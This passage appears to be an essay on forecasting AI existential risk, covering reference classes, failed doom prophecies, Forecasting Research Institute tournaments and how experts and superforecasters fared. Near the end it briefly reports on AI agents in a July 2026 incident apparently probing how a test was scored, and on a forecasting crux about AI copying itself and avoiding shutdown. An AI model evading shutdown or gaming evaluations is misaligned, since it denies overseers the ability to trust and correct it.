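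By this rule, most of Freitas-Groff's classes are analogies with numbers attached. He accepts that people can argue endlessly about classes, but thinks laying them out is still informative, because some are more plausible than others and the range shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. People who think AI is very dangerous, for example, have to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals. This is a good defence of the exercise as a way to find out why people disagree, but the averages are still not measured frequencies.

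### Failed predictions of doom

The political scientist John Mueller has recently revived the use of past prophecies as a reference class. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) lists eminent people who wrongly expected disaster. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could prevent it. People then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism before they became alarmed about AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a similar pattern in fears about overpopulation and global warming, but concedes that people should judge the reasons for each prediction separately.

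Mueller's list is good evidence that intelligent people can be confident and wrong about the end of the world, but poor evidence about how often such warnings are right, because nobody would be left to record a correct warning of extinction. Some of the warnings he lists were also partly right. The next great war did come, and it killed tens of millions of people, although the armies hardly used the chemical weapons people had feared, and European civilisation recovered.

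Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Mueller approves of a New York Times editorial that argues societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If fear was part of the reason societies restrained nuclear weapons, the lack of a nuclear war does not show that the fear was unreasonable.

His complaint that forecasts about AI are hard to refute is more convincing. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years can say, if everyone is still alive by then, that they were 90% right. Ten safe years would be only weak evidence against the forecast. A person who starts out thinking that a 10% risk and no risk are equally likely should still give the 10% view a 47% chance of having been correct, because survival had a probability of 0.9 on that view and 1 on the other.

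A single outcome cannot refute a probability forecast. Ten safe years would refute neither a high estimate of the risk nor an estimate of 0.1%. Forecasters are therefore usually judged on many forecasts together. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them should happen.

People often answer lists like Mueller's by saying that AI is different. One sceptic objected in 2026 that this reply can be used to dismiss any base rate. If history suggests that some obstacle will slow AI down, the believer imagines a system intelligent enough to get around it. Since nobody has specified the system, it can differ from past cases in whatever way the believer needs. Evidence from existing AI doesn't settle the dispute, because the danger is supposed to come from a later kind.

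The objection is fair when someone says only that "AI is different", but people can also name a specific difference that others can check. For example, television and electricity did not automate all intellectual work, but this is weak evidence about AI because neither was a machine for doing intellectual work. Sceptics need to be specific too, because "it has never happened" is true of every event before the first time it happens.

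### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to improve its estimates by choosing forecasters carefully. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together experts on the various dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. There were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others.

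Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead everyone to similar estimates. But the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently depending on the outcome. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

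Both groups' numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought but can't expose a mistake that everyone shares. Four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk in the background material were exactly 5%, which may have pulled people towards that figure. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members worry a good deal about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some participants also complained that others made little effort, and one forecaster estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future.

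In a survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another that asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. People apparently have no stable estimate in mind for events like this, and take one from cues in the question. Experts are probably less suggestible, but the base rate from a reference class could influence them in the same way.

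### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the worried experts, so the answers do not show what experts in general believe.

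The sceptics and the worried group read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason.

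The institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), tested four explanations for the gap. Misunderstanding was a poor one, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much either. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR (the group that later investigated OpenAI's agents) or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap.

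The two groups disagreed less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. The worried group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the centuries. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

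The remaining explanation was a difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. After weeks of discussion, a good part of the disagreement was still about which reference class to begin with, and more discussion of AI was unlikely to settle that.

The worried group also gave more weight to theories with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One reader of the report suggested that this difference may not reflect temperament, because people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, whereas those who expect continuity can point to the record. Another reader agreed but thought this did not strengthen the worried group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason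 for making them.

### Who was right about 2025?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI achieved.

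| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

General progress in AI raised all four scores together, so it is fairer to treat these results as evidence that the experts made one better judgement, about how fast AI would improve. That evidence favours the experts' expectations over the superforecasters' by closer to 3 to 1. If the four results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

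The experts' optimism about technology helped them on some questions but not on green technology, where both groups expected too much and the experts did worse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This supports using crude outside views, though many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast.

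The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was related to how much they worried about long-term risks, and found no clear relationship for any of the risks. This was a weak test of views about AI in particular, since most of the questions were about other subjects.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, lists the members as AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Asking the same people again shows how their views change. The panel's eighth survey repeated a question from summer 2025 for the first time, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

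Experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction by 2100, because the outcomes and dates differ.

AI systems have also become good forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore has several leading models estimate the risk of catastrophe every week. Each model does its own research online and gives reasons for its estimate (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

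AI models' skill at ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to unusual ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the main task now is to learn how quickly the models' accuracy declines on unusual questions, such as what would follow if some other event happened. People have a similar problem. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some of the most consequential areas. The models can also read what human forecasters have written about AI risk, so their agreement with people should not count as an independent opinion.

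### What follows from misjudging the speed of AI

Some superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but correcting that would barely change their forecasts of the danger. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Dividing their 0.12% risk forecast by 0.9 gives a rough estimate of 0.13% for the risk if such AI arrives. Becoming certain that it will arrive would therefore raise their forecast by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The same calculation gives about 23% for the worried group, so nearly all of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do.

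When AGI arrives could matter more. In a follow-up survey, the tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1%, more than four times as high, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. That is still below the experts' 3%.

The sceptics might have to revise their forecasts much further if their date of 2450 turned out to be centuries too late. They already accepted a 30% chance of serious harm over a thousand years. If AI became the main force shaping the future this century, some of that risk would come sooner, even if they had not changed their minds about how AI would behave. How much of it would come sooner depends on why they expected harm. An early start would add little to the risk before 2100 if they thought that a thousand years simply offers many chances for something to go wrong, but it could add a lot if they were counting on having centuries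 to prepare.

A gold medal in mathematics is evidence about ability, but not about whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would be difficult even for a very capable system, or how well governments would respond. The two sides disagreed about all three questions. Someone surprised by AI progress should be less sure of their picture of AI in general, but they can't work out from the surprise alone which of those answers to change.

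Evidence about behaviour would be more useful, and the sceptics said in 2023 that demonstrations of AI seeking power could change their minds. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is evidence of this kind, and it bears more directly on the sceptics' doubts than any benchmark score. But it does not settle the crux about self-copying and avoiding shutdown, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. If the sceptics gave new estimates now, the change from 0.12% would show how much weight they put on such demonstrations.
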